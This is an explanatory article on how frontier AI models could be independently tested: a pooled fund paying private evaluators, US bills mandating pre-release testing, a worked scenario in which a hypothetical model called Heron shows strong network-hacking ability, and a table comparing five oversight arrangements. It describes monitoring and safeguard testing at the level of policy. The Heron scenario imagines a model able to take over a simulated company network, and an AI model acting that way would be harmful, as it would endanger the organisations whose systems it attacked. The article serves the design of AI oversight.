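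The proposal would also have NIST publish the criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to a model. This is useful because the public can learn what kinds of organisation qualify, and why, while the score stays secret.

The existing centers depend on the Pentagon. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* suggests creating one for the Commerce Department. The new center could recruit from the same talent pool as industry, though it would still depend on the government.

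### Who pays the private evaluators?

American lawmakers have become interested in independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several state laws about them. California will approve such organisations but does not make developers use them. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five of them. Illinois requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit for catastrophic risks every year from 2028.

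A law that requires an audit but lets the company choose the auditor may repeat an old mistake. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to a different agency if they did not like the rating. Kalkar and colleagues want to prevent this with a compulsory fund:

1. Every company that needs an evaluation pays into the fund.
2. An administrator, whom the companies do not control, invites approved evaluators to bid and chooses among the qualified ones.
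3. The company can object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but cannot pick a replacement.
4. The administrator pays for completed work, whatever the evaluator finds.
5. A separate oversight body checks a sample of evaluations, including some chosen at random.

The best evidence that the fund could work comes from a similar reform of factory audits in Gujarat, though those audits are a much simpler kind of test. There is also a precedent in safety regulation, since drug companies already pay fees towards the US government's reviews of their products.

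The proposal has sensible rules for disputes. If a company refuses to hand over information, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The evaluator can also report that it did not have enough evidence to judge, so a company can't pass the evaluation by withholding information. If the company disputes a finding, the fund can pay a second team to review it.

The main drawback is that most of these bodies do not exist. There are also many of them, including separate organisations to certify individual evaluators and to validate their methods. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading companies release a model about every two months, so holding a new competition for each test would be too slow. The administrator could instead assign evaluators to each developer for a year, then rotate them.

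They also criticise the focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks, since the same model might be harmless when drafting emails but unfair when screening job applicants. That is a good reason to evaluate products too, but testing each use would not replace testing whether the underlying model can break into a bank's computer systems.

### Could Congress make testing compulsory?

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require government testing of some AI systems before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the requirement would apply to developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing. The Energy Department would run the programme. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the department would have 90 days after the bill became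 law to set up the programme, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding. The Energy Department's laboratories already have classified computers, but ninety days is very little time to find people to run the tests. A legal duty to submit models would not help much if the models then had to wait in a queue for testing.

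Congress has not passed the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. Bill trackers differ on the bill's progress. LegisLetter shows only its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, while The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists hearings in a different committee.

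More recent proposals mix public and private testing:

| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026 | The US center, and private organisations that it licenses | Run the center on up to $100 million a year, ten times its present budget |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 | Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department, every six months | Suspend or restrict development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
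| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | Government auditors, whom the commerce secretary could send in | Demand proof of reasonable precautions and perhaps block a release |

FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives the funding figure, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the power to suspend development. The Senate details come from *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters article in Ya Libnan. Companies could challenge a blocked release in federal court. Both the Senate measure and the House draft would override some state laws.

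In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the House draft and the FRONTIER AI Act as proposals. Any compulsory scheme also needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. President Trump said in September that the government already had adequate powers, and signed the voluntary accord two weeks later.

The proposals differ most in how bad a result has to be before the government can act. Anthropic has suggested its own bill to Congress that would let the government step in only over an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain causes. This high threshold protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but test results usually show only that a model could do something dangerous if the wrong person used it, which might not count as an imminent risk.

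### One model in a mixed system

Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron, and early tests suggest that it is very good at hacking. This is how an American mixed system could divide the work, using parts of the proposals above:

| Test | Who designs it | Who runs it | Who sees the evidence | Who judges | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early hacking tests | Developer and US center | Developer | Both, including records of failed runs | US center | Developer |
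| Classified hacking test | NSA | A federally funded research center, at a secure site | The research center, NSA and US center | NSA | US center, in general terms |
| Attacks on safeguards | US center | US center, remotely | US center and developer | US center | US center, once the developer has fixed the faults |
| Check of the company's controls | Private evaluator | The same evaluator, in the developer's offices | Evaluator, company board and US center | Evaluator | Evaluator, with narrow redactions |

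Six weeks before the planned launch, the developer gives the US center a checkpoint of Heron. In the developer's own test, Heron takes over a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Two weeks later, the research center receives a newer version with its safeguards off. The developer's engineers help get it working but never see the classified questions. The research center also repeats the developer's test, and Heron succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts.

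Meanwhile, the private evaluator, assigned and paid by a pooled fund, confirms that the research center has the version of Heron that the developer plans to release. The evaluator also finds that some of the developer's staff leave Heron running overnight with internet access and little monitoring.

Someone has to put these findings together. A model that can take over a network may be acceptable if the company watches it closely, and weak monitoring may be acceptable for a model that can't do much harm. Heron has both problems, but the hacking testers and the private evaluator each saw only one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit when several organisations share it. The US center could be the lead auditor for Heron, since it sees the evidence from every test.

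#### What if they disagree?

The developer says that Heron's 2 successes in 10 attempts put it below the danger threshold, while the research center's 6 in 10 puts it above. With so few attempts, both could have reported their results accurately. If Heron's true success rate were the same in both tests, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The first step is therefore to run more attempts.

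Suppose each team makes 40 attempts, and the developer's team succeeds 8 times and the other team 24 times. A gap this large would now occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The teams compare their records and find that the developer stopped each attempt too early. They agree on the facts, but the developer still argues that Heron would fail against a real bank, which would have defenders, unlike the simulated network.

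The two sides disagree about what the result means, and more attempts on the same network cannot resolve that. A second team that had no part in the original tests could add active defenders and try again. If the two sides still disagreed, the NSA would decide whether Heron is a covered frontier model. The developer's objection and any dissent from the research center would go into the record, and the US center would publish the parts that did not have to stay secret.

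The NSA's decision would not settle whether the developer could release Heron. Under the present order, the developer could go ahead, knowing that the government might respond with export controls. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the commerce secretary would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Senate plan, the government might block the release, and the developer could go to court. Whether Heron stayed off the market during the case would then matter a great deal, because competitors might release something better within a few months.

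Conversely, the NSA might be satisfied while the private evaluator thought the company's monitoring was dangerously weak. The evaluator could not stop the release, but it could tell the company's board and publish its report, so officials could not later claim they hadn't been warned.

### How do the five arrangements compare?

These ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far, and most of the evidence on resident inspectors comes from outside AI. Independence here means independence from both developers and politicians.

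| Arrangement | Speed | Technical quality | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing released models only | **Poor.** The result arrives after people can already use the model | **Fair.** Open-weight models are easy to examine, but filters hide what closed ones can do | **Poor** for closed models, which testers see only as customers do; **good** for open-weight ones | **Fairly good.** Developers have no access to withhold, but politicians can still stop a report |
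| Separate agency with early access | **Good** if it gets checkpoints early and keeps its accounts open | **Good** with enough staff and computing power, as UK AISI has shown | **Fair.** It can get safeguards-off versions but sees little of the company's internal systems | **Fair.** It has its own staff and money, but developers can refuse it a model and politicians can interfere |
| Joint testing | **Good.** The developer's engineers can quickly explain results and fix faults | **Good** for improving safeguards, but shared methods can miss the same dangers | **Good.** Testers can see details such as a filter's scores | **Fairly weak.** The developer may steer the questions, and political pressure remains |
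| Resident government inspectors | **Fair.** They can notice problems early, but long tests and final decisions take just as long | **Uncertain.** They learn how the company works, but familiarity can make them careless | **Very good** if the law gives them a right to enter and look around | **Fairly weak.** They may grow close to the company, and they still answer to politicians |
| Delegated testing | **Good** when the developer or a standing contractor does it, since there is little to set up | **Mixed.** Developers know their models best but may not look for awkward results | **Good** for the tester, but the government may see only what the tester passes on | **Poor** if the developer tests itself or chooses its tester; **fairly good** if an independent fund chooses and pays |
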